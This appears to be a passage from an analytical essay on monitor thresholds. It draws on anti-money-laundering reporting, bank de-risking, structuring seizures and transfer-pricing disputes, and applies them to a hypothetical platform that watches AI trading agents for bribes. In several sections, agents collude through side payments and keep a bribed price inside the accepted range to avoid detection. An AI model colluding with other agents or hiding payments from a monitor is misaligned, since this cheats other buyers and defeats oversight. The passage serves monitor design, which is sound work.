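A low threshold makes sense when a missed bribe is very costly and few honest trades resemble bribes. If each missed bribe cost $5,000 and blocking an honest trade still cost $5, the cut-off probability would be 0.1%. The monitor would then catch 98% of large bribes and flag 17% of honest trades. Multiplying both costs by the same factor would not change the cut-off, which depends only on their ratio. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a low threshold, because the honest trades may be just as valuable.

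A strict threshold also needs a mild response. If the platform added a $100 penalty to each of those flags, the number of honest trades would fall by 97% and their total surplus by 85%. The platform could instead review trades flagged at the 0.1% cut-off and reserve suspensions for much stronger evidence. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (2021) studies the related idea of letting a court's punishment vary with the quality of the information.

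A high threshold is better when there is a lot of honest trade and it is fragile, meaning that many trades have a surplus close to the expected penalty. Kaplow can imagine cases where the best rule is close to immunity because so much useful activity is at risk and the harm is so small. Very small payments between machines may be especially fragile. The payments that Ling and colleagues counted averaged about 32 cents. If such trades had a mean surplus of 10 cents, a $100 penalty would deter 63% of them even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

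## What happens when the monitor is punished only for what it misses?

The best threshold depends on how much harm missed bribes and false positives each cause. A monitor punished only for missed bribes has a reason to set its threshold too low, which harms honest traders. Banks have had this incentive for decades, and economists disagree about how much it has damaged the reports banks send to governments.

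### Who pays for a bank's mistakes

US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Launderers get around this rule by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, so in 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report. It kept the meaning of "suspicious" vague so that launderers couldn't plan around it. Banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, which forwards them to investigators.

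A bank that fails to report a launderer risks a large fine. In the early 2000s, AmSouth Bank paid $50 million and Riggs Bank $25 million for not filing reports. Banks pay no fine for reporting an honest customer, and federal law tries to protect them from lawsuits by the customers they report, according to *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009). The bank may lose an offended customer, but the customer suffers most of the harm. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

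### How larger fines can make reports worthless

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models this arrangement as a game between a bank and the government over a single transfer:

1. The bank pays to monitor the transfer and receives a private signal, which is either bad or good.
2. It decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
3. Investigators see whether there is a report, but not the signal behind it, and decide how hard to look.
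4. If they find laundering that the bank did not report, they fine the bank.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's signal about each transfer is right 90% of the time. The bank gets a bad signal for 90 laundering transfers and 90 honest ones, and a good signal for 10 laundering transfers and 810 honest ones. If it reports only the transfers with bad signals, half of its reports are correct, and only 1.2% of the transfers it doesn't report are laundering.

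The model has no fixed limit on the number of investigations. But each step closer to certainty takes more effort, so investigators look harder when guilt is more likely. Suppose they learn the truth about 80% of the reported transfers and 2% of the others, in proportion to the likelihood of guilt. They catch 72 of the 100 launderers. Without useful reports, every transfer has the same 10% chance of being laundering, so investigators learn the truth about 16% of all transfers and catch only 16 launderers. They learn the truth about 160 transfers in both cases, but good reports help them choose the transfers that are more likely to be laundering.

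Now suppose that monitoring a transfer costs the bank $2 and filing a report costs $100. With no fine, the bank does neither. A fine of about $11,400 is enough to make it monitor transfers and report the bad signals. When the signal is good, staying silent leads to a fine only about once in 4,200 cases, because the bank is fined only if the transfer is laundering and investigators find out. The bank therefore saves money by not reporting good signals until the fine exceeds about $420,000, above which it reports every transfer.

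| Fine | What the bank reports | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Launderers caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | 16 |
| $11,400 to $420,000 | Bad signals only | 180 | 72 |
| Above $420,000 | Every transfer | 1,000 | 16 |

Reporting everything is worse than reporting nothing, because investigators catch no more launderers and the bank has paid for all the monitoring and paperwork. The change is abrupt because the signal has only two values. A real bank would probably report weaker and weaker cases as the fine rose.

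Takáts therefore recommends lower fines. In Kaplow's model, the fine on a wrongdoer should be as large as possible, but Takáts considers fines on an informant, where a larger fine can make the information less useful.

Takáts also proposes a fee for each report, because every report makes the others less useful and the bank ignores that effect. The fee becomes more important as reporting gets cheaper. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to 25 cents, the bank would report everything once the fine passed $1,050, but it would take a fine of about $1,160 to make it monitor transfers, so no fine would produce useful reports. With a $1 fee, any fine between about $1,270 and $5,250 would work. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to change behaviour, not raise revenue.

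The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators then examine every transfer more closely, so the bank is more likely to be fined for laundering it missed. If the harm rose by a fifth, the largest safe fine in the example would fall from $420,000 to $350,000. Takáts argues that the United States instead raised fines as it increased investigations after the attacks of September 2001.

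### The American evidence

Takáts compares the model with US records from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution for laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for neglecting suspicious activity reports grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers rose by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions were filing more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

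This fits the model, but it doesn't show that fines caused the decline. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN issued its first fines for neglected reports. Takáts also counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so a drug trafficker convicted with the help of a bank report might not be counted. The complaint about defensive filing is more direct evidence of the motive, though it comes from an agency with an interest in receiving better reports. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers the remedies as suggestions for debate.

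### More reports without worse reports in Italy

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, tested whether pressure on banks lowers the quality of their reports. They followed 736 Italian banks through 2012 and 2013, when the authorities inspected 325 of them, and compared changes in reporting at the inspected banks with changes at similar uninspected banks. An inspection raised the number of reports a bank filed by about 18%. The increase came mainly from banks that then faced disciplinary action, which ranged from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine.

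Italy's financial intelligence unit rates the risk in each suspicious-transaction report it receives. After an inspection, a bank filed about 1.6 more low-rated reports and 1.7 more high-rated reports a quarter, so the average quality hardly changed. In the published version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), Gara and colleagues also looked at what investigators did with the reports, and again found that the number of useful reports had increased.

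The authorities didn't choose banks at random, so an unmeasured difference between the two groups may explain part of the result. The study also measures the effect of an inspection under existing penalties, not the effect of a larger fine. Takáts predicts that pressure improves reports up to a point, and Italian banks may not have reached that point. Still, the result is good evidence that more pressure doesn't always produce mostly useless reports.

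A second Italian study reaches a less favourable conclusion. In 2009 Italy moved from fixed reporting criteria to a system that relied more on banks' own judgement. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) examined how this affected false positives and misses, using provincial data from 2009 to 2012 and national figures. Nationally, the intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the reports it analysed in 2008, 21% in 2009, 13% in 2010 and 4% in 2011. The researchers attribute the rise to banks crying wolf and the later fall to new software at the unit.

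The dismissal rate is an imperfect measure of false positives because it depends on the unit's methods as well as on the banks' reports. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues had no data on misses. They infer from their model that misses fell, since it predicts fewer misses when banks demand less evidence before reporting. Their evidence that banks did so is also weak. They estimate the banks' threshold from the number of reports relative to crime, so an increase in reports will tend to look like a lower threshold, whatever its cause. They also write that laundering fell as the threshold rose, but their regression table shows the opposite.

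### Fewer reports in the Netherlands

The Netherlands also gave banks more discretion, in 2005, but there the number of reports fell. Unger and van Waarden found that institutions other than money-transfer firms filed 50,631 reports in 2005 and 25,093 in 2007. The Dutch intelligence unit judged almost half of the banks' 2007 reports suspicious. Laundering convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. The maximum fine for not reporting was €150,000, and almost no one had to pay any fine. Unger and van Waarden see this as support for Takáts's advice to lower fines, but doubt that the United States could follow it, because heavy penalties and lawsuits are so much a part of its legal system.

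A comparison of only two countries can't separate the effect of low fines from other differences. The Netherlands also raised the amount above which banks had to report some transactions automatically, from €10,000 to €15,000, and this alone would have reduced the number of reports. The Dutch unit could check reports against police, tax and social security records, which may have helped to produce the convictions. If money-transfer firms are included, the total rose to 214,040 reports in 2007. The decline also didn't last, as DNB, the Dutch central bank, has since written that banks' reports of unusual transactions have "risen sharply".

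### American rule changes in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have started to reduce the pressure on banks to report everything. In October 2025, FinCEN clarified when institutions must file suspicious activity reports and eased some of the filing burden, according to LexBlog's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). In April 2026, it proposed a broader reform meant to make banks' controls more useful to law enforcement (FinCEN, 2026). In that proposal, FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction (Greenberg Traurig, *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*).

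In July, the Federal Reserve made a matching proposal for its supervisors to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In November, FinCEN proposed changes to banks' checks on their customers. The FDIC (2026), which supervises many US banks, welcomed the changes as a way to focus effort on the greatest threats.

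If regulators adopt these proposals, a bank will have less to fear from missing a single launderer, much as if they had cut the fine in Takáts's model. However, the proposals don't include a fee for reports. Requiring fewer reports would help, but making each one easier to file could work against the reform, because it would give banks another reason to file too many.

### The same incentive on a platform for AI agents

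No one has tested this incentive on a monitor of AI agents, so we can only infer its effect from banking and from the platform example. In that example, a missed bribe costs $50. The buyer who overpaid loses $30 of that, and suppose the operator loses the other $20 because buyers leave the platform. Blocking an honest trade costs $5, but the operator loses only its commission, say 20 cents, and the two agents' owners lose the rest.

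The table shows the threshold that would cost the operator least under each rule, with all other assumptions unchanged from the original calculation. The last column gives the total losses to everyone, excluding fines because they only transfer money between parties.

| What the operator pays for | Discount that draws a flag | Honest trades flagged a month | Bribes missed a month | Total monthly cost |
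|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's losses | 50% | 620 | 154 | $10,800 |
| Its own losses | 35% | 4,200 | 51 | $23,400 |
| Its own losses and a $30 fine for each miss | 28% | 7,700 | 29 | $39,900 |
| Its own losses and a $500 fine for each miss | 13% | 25,900 | 5 | $129,600 |

Even without a fine, the operator flags almost seven times as many honest trades as it should, including A's clearance sale at $18. A $30 fine, equal to the buyer's loss, makes the result worse because the operator still ignores most of the harm from false positives. With or without the fine, the monitor does more damage than having no monitor, which would cost $25,000 a month. Competition would limit the problem if agents could easily move to another platform, because the operator would lose more than one commission for each false positive.

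Reviewers would also have far more to read. Suppose a team checks flagged trades to decide which agents to expel, and has time for 3,000 a month. At the best threshold, the monitor flags 970 trades, so the team can check them all and find 346 bribes. With a $500 fine, the monitor flags about 26,400. If the team picks 3,000 of those at random, it will find only about 56 bribes, even though the monitor has flagged nearly every bribe.

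The Italian intelligence unit had a similar backlog after 2009. The gap between the reports it received and those it analysed grew from 8% of reports in 2008 to 37% in 2011. It fell to 8% in 2012, after the unit installed new software and hired more staff. A platform could probably automate much of its reviewing too, although this would not help the honest agents whose trades the monitor had already blocked.

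Reviewers on a platform might also have an advantage over the investigators in Takáts's model, who can't see how strong the bank's suspicion was. If the monitor passes on a score with each flag, reviewers can start with the most suspicious trades. They would find about 430 bribes by checking the 3,000 largest discounts, even with 26,400 flags.

But an operator that fears fines may not report its scores honestly. After inspections, the Italian banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk, but only 7% more that they rated low-risk. The intelligence unit's own ratings showed no such shift. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may only have wanted to look more diligent. If an operator inflated its scores, reviewers would have a harder time finding the bribes.

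An operator liable for every miss could also refuse to deal with whole groups of agents, as some banks have done with customers they consider risky.

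## How much honest trade did anti-money-laundering caution suppress?

A bank can protect itself from fines by filing more reports, or by no longer serving customers it might one day have to report. When banks withdraw from whole groups of customers or countries to avoid the risk of penalties, it is called de-risking, and an honest customer can lose its account this way even if none of its payments were ever flagged. No one has calculated how much honest trade the world has lost to de-risking. The best evidence covers exporters in four countries, where the loss was large.

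Suppose a small foreign bank pays a large one $50,000 a year in fees, and checking the small bank costs $30,000. The large bank makes a profit, so it keeps the customer. If regulators then demand checks that cost $60,000, the large bank loses $10,000 a year and has a reason to drop the small one. Fines can have the same effect. A one in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 billion fine costs $100,000 a year on average, twice what the small bank pays. The large bank could investigate further to find out which of its small customers are safe, but dropping all of those in a risky country is cheaper.

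### Banks that carry other banks' payments

The best-documented withdrawal is from correspondent banking, in which a large bank (the correspondent) holds deposits from a smaller one (the respondent) and carries its cross-border payments. The banks of a furniture maker in Croatia and its customer in Texas usually hold no accounts with each other, so a correspondent moves the money between them. Correspondents also provide letters of credit, which assure an exporter of payment if it ships the goods as agreed. A few banks dominate the business. The five largest in the United States hold 92% of the country's trade finance claims (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, *Broken Relationships*, 2023).

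In June 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas received a US fine of $8.9 billion for violating sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. It had set aside only $1.1 billion, and the previous record was the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in 2012. The US Department of Justice also made clear that it could bring a case in a US court over any transaction in the world that threatened the integrity of the American financial system. Correspondent banks then reconsidered which customers were worth the risk. The number of correspondent relationships worldwide fell by about 25% between 2011 and 2020, according to *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

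At the end of 2019, Borchert and colleagues asked respondent banks why their correspondents had left, and 91 banks in 28 countries completed the survey. The most common answer, given by 37%, was that the business no longer justified the cost of extra checks. Another 32% blamed stricter enforcement of the rules on money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3% cited weaker demand from their own customers. These are the opinions of banks that depend on the service and may prefer to blame regulation rather than their own weak controls. But the banks also reported practical difficulties. In *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*, Borchert, de Haas and colleagues report that the share that found it hard or impossible to get access to US dollars rose from 7% in 2013 to 26% in 2019.

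### Exporters whose banks lost a correspondent

*Broken Relationships* follows exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020. The researchers used interviews and the survey to find out when each of 23 local banks had lost correspondent banks, and took the exporters' accounts from a commercial database. They matched each affected exporter with an unaffected one in the same country and industry that had similar exports, assets and productivity.

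They then used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. If exports fell by 10% at the affected firms and rose by 5% at the matched firms over the same years, they would attribute the 15-point gap to the loss of the correspondent. This is right only if exports would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups. The two groups' exports did move together in the years before the loss according to the main statistical method, although a second method showed small differences.

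The 2023 version mainly compares towns, treating every exporter in a town as affected if at least one local branch belonged to a bank that had lost a correspondent. Newer results, which two of the researchers summarise in IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), are based on each firm's main bank instead. The table gives the differences between affected firms and similar unaffected ones.

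| Exporters compared | Outcome | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main bank lost a correspondent | Probability of exporting | 5.2 points lower | 19.8 points lower after four years |
| Main bank lost a correspondent | Export revenue | – | 57% lower after four years |
| A bank in town lost a correspondent | Probability of exporting | 3.8 points lower | 35.2 points lower after four years |
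| A bank in town lost a correspondent | Export revenue | No clear effect | 53% lower after two years |
| A bank in town lost a correspondent | Number of employees | 3.3% lower | 11.8% lower after four years |

Small and young firms suffered most because they found it hardest to switch to a bank that could still handle foreign payments. The number of correspondents a firm's bank started with also mattered, since a bank with only two or three has few alternatives after losing one and may struggle to serve its exporters.

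Some firms replaced the lost exports with domestic sales, but in the town comparison this took more than two years and total revenue still fell. This replacement is less certain than the fall in exports, because an earlier version of the work, *Global Payment Disruptions and Firm-Level Exports* (De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz, 2022), found that firms did not replace any of the lost exports with domestic sales. Many other firms lost revenue, laid off workers or closed, though the 2024 summary gives no figure for closures.

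The two estimates of the effect on the probability of exporting after four years, 20 and 35 points, are far apart. This may be partly because the database records a main bank mostly for larger firms, which cope better. The estimates for later years also rest on fewer firms. The 2023 analysis by main bank includes 5,441 affected firms in the year of the loss but only 1,422 four years later. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

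The sum of these losses could also exceed the region's total loss, because some of the trade may have moved to other exporters. If a Croatian furniture maker can't take payment from a customer in Texas, the customer may buy from another Croatian firm. In line with this, Borchert and colleagues found that losing a correspondent did less damage to a firm when more of its domestic competitors had the same problem. The switch is still a loss if the competitor's furniture is worse or more expensive, but a smaller one than the first firm's accounts would suggest.

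The study also doesn't separate honest exporters from dishonest ones. Launderers move money with inflated or duplicate invoices, so some of the lost exports may never have been real. But correspondent banks cut off entire banks and all their customers. If one in 20 affected exporters had been a launderer, the other 19 would have lost access to foreign payments because of someone else's conduct.

### Export growth across 17 countries

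Before they had these firm-level results, the same researchers compared export growth across 17 economies of emerging Europe in the year before and the year after the BNP Paribas fine. Growth was 6 to 8 percentage points lower in countries that lost many correspondent banks than in countries that lost few. ZEW's press release, *Withdrawal of Correspondent Banks Slows Down European Emerging Markets*, gives the figure as six to eight per cent, which would be a much smaller effect. Exports had been growing by 15% a year on average, so a drop of 8 percentage points would leave growth of 7%, while an 8 per cent cut in the growth rate would leave almost 14%.

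The 2023 version of *Broken Relationships* again finds an 8-point gap for exports, and a 24-point gap for imports. Imports may depend more on banks because sellers in rich countries often want a letter of credit before they ship to poorer ones.

This comparison is weaker than the one between firms. The researchers counted how many correspondents each country lost between 2011 and 2016, but the trade figures end in 2015. Some correspondents may also have left because trade was already weak. The researchers describe these estimates as less cleanly identified and use them mainly to check that the four countries weren't unusual.

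### Seizing money because of a deposit pattern

De-risking harms people whom no monitor has flagged, but a simple rule can also harm the people it flags, as American seizures for "structuring" show. Federal law forbids customers to split up cash deposits or withdrawals to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Several deposits of $9,900 look like structuring, but a shop that takes in about that much cash every day would leave the same record. The offence depends on what the customer knew and intended, which the record doesn't show.

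*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, reviewed how the tax service's criminal investigators had used this law. The auditors randomly sampled 306 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 and could determine whether the money was legal in 278 of them. In 252 of those, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or was involved in one, apart from the alleged structuring. Investigators had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case.

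Investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of transactions and usually interviewed the owners only after taking the money. In 54 investigations, the owner offered a realistic explanation, and in 43 of these the auditors found no sign that anyone had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners fought the case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

Many of the 231 owners may still have broken the law, because splitting deposits to avoid a report is illegal even when the money was earned legally. They count as false positives only because the programme's stated purpose was to disrupt criminal enterprises. By that standard, 47 of the 278 seizures (17%) were correct, counting those that involved tax violations. The true share could be higher, because some prosecutors favoured quick seizures and settlements, which left little time to find out where the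 money came from. The 17% is a measure of precision, so the false-positive rate remains unknown.

The IRS had announced in October 2014 that it would stop pursuing such cases except in special circumstances. Structuring investigations that involved civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year. Several agencies had a financial interest in the seizures under the old policy. Other federal, state and local agencies received $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from seizures made in fiscal years 2012 to 2015.

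A platform could repeat this mistake if it punished agents for staying just inside its limits. If the monitor flags credits priced below $20, honest and colluding sellers may both charge exactly $20. If the operator then treated that price as evasion, honest sellers would have no safe way to discount.

### Payments that took another route

The evidence from exporters seems at first to conflict with the totals for world payments. BIS reports that in 2020 the number of correspondent relationships fell by another 4%, while the volume of cross-border payments rose by 2% and their value by 7%. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* notes that payment messages had not declined by 2019, despite the loss of about 20% of relationships since 2012. It explains that banks in smaller countries may have found intermediaries to deal with correspondents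 for them, so that payments passed through a longer chain.

Both findings can be true. Small exporters in Bosnia account for a tiny part of world payments, so growth elsewhere would easily hide their losses. Longer payment chains could also keep the number of messages from falling, if each extra bank sends its own message. Rerouting also costs money. For respondent banks that kept their access to correspondent services, the price rose by an average of 35% between 2017 and 2019, according to Borchert and colleagues. A large exporter can absorb such costs more easily than a firm that sends two shipments a year.

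A study of a milder measure found smaller effects. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, publishes a "greylist" of countries with weak controls. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki found that countries added to a list of this kind received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. They found only limited evidence of an effect on trade. However, listing a country leaves its banks' accounts open and may lead to closer checks on some payments, whereas closing an account stops all payments through it.

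Banks also left for reasons unrelated to laundering rules. The trade magazine ACAMS Today lists low interest rates and changes in banks' appetite for risk among the causes, alongside penalties and compliance costs. If a correspondent would have closed an unprofitable business anyway, caution about crime didn't cause the lost exports. The survey of respondent banks suggests that this caution was a major cause. So does *Clean Money, High Costs* (Stebunovs 2025), which finds that laundering risk adds more to the cost of cross-border payments in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. Neither source shows what share of the closures caution explains.

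### The crime that de-risking prevented

Some of the withdrawals were justified. Moldova lost 56% of its correspondent banks between 2011 and 2016 and Latvia lost 14%, and banks in those two countries had helped move at least $20 billion of illicit money between 2010 and 2014. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance lost more correspondents worldwide. But a country's poor controls are only weak evidence that a particular exporter there is dishonest.

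Banks can stop payments to people on a sanctions list more easily than payments to launderers, whom they must first identify. Bandyopadhyay and Heywood (2024), in *Impact of Sanctions*, examined payments through a network of banks before and after governments sanctioned many people and companies over the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Payments to the newly sanctioned parties fell, though not to zero.

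None of these studies measures how much laundering was prevented by ending these relationships. Some of the laundering probably moved elsewhere along with the honest payments. ACAMS Today reports that de-risking forces some customers into less regulated channels, where investigators may see less than before. The lost exports show that de-risking did considerable harm, but without a figure for the crime prevented, they can't show that it did more harm than good overall.

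### Excluding groups of AI agents

The same arithmetic could lead a platform to exclude honest agents. On the example platform, the operator earns 20 cents per trade. Suppose it has to spend $5 a month checking each agent. An agent that makes 20 trades a month brings in $4, so the operator saves $1 a month by removing it. The agent and its partners lose $100 a month, at an average surplus of $5 per trade.

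If such small agents make a tenth of the platform's honest trades, excluding them all destroys about $50,000 of surplus a month. Wrongly blocking individual trades cost only $3,100 a month at the best threshold, and missing every bribe would cost $25,000. Excluding the small agents would also stop their bribes, but that saves at most $2,500 if they pay a tenth of the total. Excluding the whole group is therefore likely to lose more than wrongly blocking individual trades, and the monitor's error rates wouldn't include that loss.

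Two differences from banking could shrink this loss. First, software can look for new partners much faster than a Croatian manufacturer can find a new bank. If nine-tenths of the excluded trades moved to other platforms at no cost, the loss would fall to about $5,000 a month, which is still more than the cost of the blocked trades. Speed would help less if most agents depended on a few payment networks, as exporters depend on a few correspondent banks, or if platforms shared their lists of excluded agents.

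Software could also make checks much cheaper. If it cut the cost of checking an agent from $5 a month to 20 cents, even an agent that made one trade a month would cover the cost of its own check. But cheaper checks wouldn't remove the fear of fines. With a $500 fine for each missed bribe, the operator in the earlier example still paid 2.5 cents per trade in fines, despite its very low threshold. In a group that pays bribes ten times as often, fines at the same threshold would come to 25 cents per trade, more than the operator's commission. The operator would have to flag even more of the group's trades or drop the group, although 95% of those trades are honest.

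Country is an obvious way for a bank to group its customers, and a platform might similarly group agents by the model they run on. If its monitor flagged weak bargaining as side payments, as it might with the Haiku agents in Project Deal, an operator under pressure could exclude every agent built on the cheaper model. Small firms would probably be overrepresented among the owners of those agents, as they were among the exporters that lost most.

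Excluded agents could sometimes keep trading through an intermediary that the platform still accepts, much as small banks now reach correspondents through other banks. They would pay the intermediary a fee, and the monitor would see only the intermediary's name on their trades. This would make it harder to tell which two agents were dealing with each other, and so to connect a cheap sale with an auction that one of them had agreed to lose.

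## What do transfer-pricing disputes show about judging a price from outside?

Tax authorities are a closer comparison for a monitor of AI agents than banks are, because they have to judge prices, while banks mostly judge customers and patterns of payment. When two companies in the same multinational group trade with each other, the price between them (the transfer price) determines how much profit each reports, and so which country taxes it. An authority that sees an odd price must decide whether it is a real price or a disguised transfer of profit.

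Suppose a parent company makes a pump for $60 and sells it to its foreign subsidiary, which resells it for $140. The group makes $80 before tax on each pump, whatever the subsidiary pays the parent. If the parent's country taxes profit at 25% and the subsidiary's at 10%, a transfer price of $100 gives each company $40 of profit, and the group pays $14 in tax. A transfer price of $85 moves $15 of profit abroad and cuts the tax to $11.75. The parent's country loses tax because of a sale it had no part in, much as a buyer overpays because one bidder bribes another.

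### Testing a price against eight others

The arm's-length price is the price that unrelated parties would have agreed for the same transaction. The transfer-pricing guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) follow this principle, as do US regulations. As Chief Judge Colloton (2025) explains in *Medtronic, Inc, etc. v. CIR*, the US tax authority may move income between companies under common control until their results match what independent companies would have earned in the same circumstances. It must estimate those results using whichever of several methods is most reliable in each case.

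The most direct way is to look for comparables, which are similar sales between unrelated companies. Say the authority finds eight sales of similar pumps. It first adjusts for the differences it can measure. One seller charged $98 with delivery included, but the parent doesn't deliver, so the authority subtracts the $6 cost of delivery and counts the sale at $92. After such adjustments, the eight prices are $80, $88, $92, $97, $103, $108, $112 and $124.

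The authority next turns these prices into a range. If it is confident it has adjusted for every important difference, under US rules the range can run from the lowest price to the highest, and the group's price of $85 passes. Usually some differences remain that no one can measure, and the authority then normally uses the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prices. This range runs from $90, halfway between the second and third prices, to $110, halfway between the sixth and seventh.

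The price of $85 now fails. The authority normally raises it to the median of $100, halfway between the two middle prices, and taxes the parent on another $15 per pump. The OECD's guidelines also accept the interquartile range and the median when the comparables are imperfect, though they leave authorities more choice. The same price can therefore pass or fail against the same eight sales, depending on how far the authority trusts its own adjustments. A small change in price can also have a large effect on the tax. A group that charges $90 owes nothing more, but if it charges $89, the authority taxes it as if it had charged $100.

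### Honest prices outside the range

Four of the eight comparables ($80, $88, $112 and $124) lie outside the interquartile range, although all eight were honest sales between strangers. The range leaves out about half of the prices in any set of comparables used to build it. Collecting 800 prices instead of eight would estimate the ends of the range more precisely, but about 400 honest prices would still lie outside it.

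A single tax authority has only half of this problem, because the parent's country loses tax only when the price is too low. Its tax authority would wrongly correct about a quarter of honest prices. A monitor has to check for prices that are too high as well as too low, because a bribe can go to the buyer or the seller.

On the example platform, where honest prices have a standard deviation of 20%, the interquartile range extends about 13.5% on either side of the benchmark. For credits that normally sell for $30, that is roughly $26 to $34. A monitor that flagged every price outside the range would catch 495 of the 500 large bribes each month, but it would also flag almost 50,000 honest trades, so only 1% of its flags would be correct.

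A bribe can also be hidden within the range. If two agents would honestly have settled on $33, they can record the sale at $27 instead, and both prices are inside the range. This moves $6 to the buyer, enough to keep B out of the earlier auction.

A price outside the range is therefore only a reason to look for other evidence. Suppose that in every bribe, the agent that gains from the odd price also stays out of an auction that the other agent wins, and that this happens by coincidence in 1% of honest trades. If the monitor flags only trades with both signs, its false flags fall from almost 50,000 to about 500, and half of its flags are correct. The second sign helps this much only if it is unrelated to price among honest trades. If busy agents both skip auctions and accept worse prices, the monitor will flag more honest trades.

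Multinationals can stay within the interquartile range more easily than agents could, because the parent controls both sides of the sale and an honest group can aim for the middle. Two unrelated agents bargaining over credits that expire on Friday can't arrange to settle at the median, and A's clearance price of $18 would be far outside the range.

### Four valuations of the same licences

Unlike pumps, many things that multinationals sell internally have no close substitutes. Medtronic makes heart and nerve stimulators and the leads that connect them to the body. Its US parent owns the technology, and a subsidiary in Puerto Rico makes the products under licence, paying the parent a royalty on its sales. A lower royalty leaves more profit in Puerto Rico and less in the parent's taxable income. By September 2025, Medtronic and the IRS, the US tax service, had spent nearly fifteen years in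 litigation over the right royalty for 2005 and 2006.

The dispute grew out of an audit of Medtronic's 2002 tax return. Medtronic and the IRS settled on royalties of 44% for devices and 26% for leads, a compromise that neither considered an arm's-length price, according to KPMG's *Eighth Circuit* (2025). They then disagreed about how to apply it to later years. The IRS wanted nearly $1.4 billion more in tax for 2005 and 2006, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *A partial win for the IRS in long-running tax dispute with Medtronic* reports.

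Medtronic argued that its parent's 1992 patent licence to Pacesetter, a competitor then owned by Siemens, was a comparable transaction. The Tax Court accepted this licence as the starting point, made its own adjustments and arrived at royalties close to the earlier compromise. According to KPMG, Medtronic owed $26.7 million for 2005 but had overpaid $12.4 million for 2006. The net amount was about 1% of what the IRS had sought.

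An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2018 because the Tax Court had not explained well enough why the Pacesetter licence was comparable. After a second trial, the Tax Court decided it wasn't comparable. According to Kluwer International Tax Blog's *Medtronic I, II and III* (2022), Pacesetter had received 342 patents and the Puerto Rican subsidiary 1,800, and by April 2006 only about 6% of the subsidiary's patents were also in the Pacesetter licence. The subsidiary had also received trade secrets, know-how and regulatory approvals. Pacesetter's profit margin on products made under its licence averaged 29%, while Medtronic's averaged 54%.

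Medtronic replied that one clause of the Pacesetter agreement made up for these differences. The clause let either company license most of the other's later patents for no more than 15% in total, however valuable they turned out to be. The appeals judges rejected this argument in 2025 because the clause covered only patents, and the evidence showed that the know-how and approvals were valuable too.

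The IRS preferred to compare profits instead of prices, which doesn't require finding a similar licence. It chose five independent manufacturers and calculated how much they earned relative to their assets. If they earned $10 a year on every $100 of assets, for example, a subsidiary with $500 million of assets should earn about $50 million, and the parent should receive the rest of the profit as a royalty. By the IRS's figures, this method left the Puerto Rican subsidiary with only 12% to 14% of the profit.

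The Tax Court rejected that result as unreasonable, partly because the five companies also made lower-risk devices. It combined parts of both sides' methods into a third, which again used the Pacesetter licence as a starting point. The four valuations divide the profit very differently:

| Valuation | Royalty on devices | Royalty on leads | Puerto Rico's share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise after the 2002 audit | 44% | 26% | 44.4% |
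| First Tax Court ruling | 44% | 22% | 45.9% |
| Second Tax Court ruling | 48.8% | 48.8% | 31.3% |
| The IRS's proposal for 2005 and 2006 | – | – | 12–14% |

In September 2025, the appeals court set aside the second ruling too. Colloton reasoned that if the Pacesetter licence was too different to be a comparable, it was also too unreliable to be a starting point. He also found that the Tax Court had been too strict in judging whether the IRS's five companies were comparable. Differences between products affect operating profits less than they affect prices, so companies that make different products can still be similar enough for their profits to be compared.

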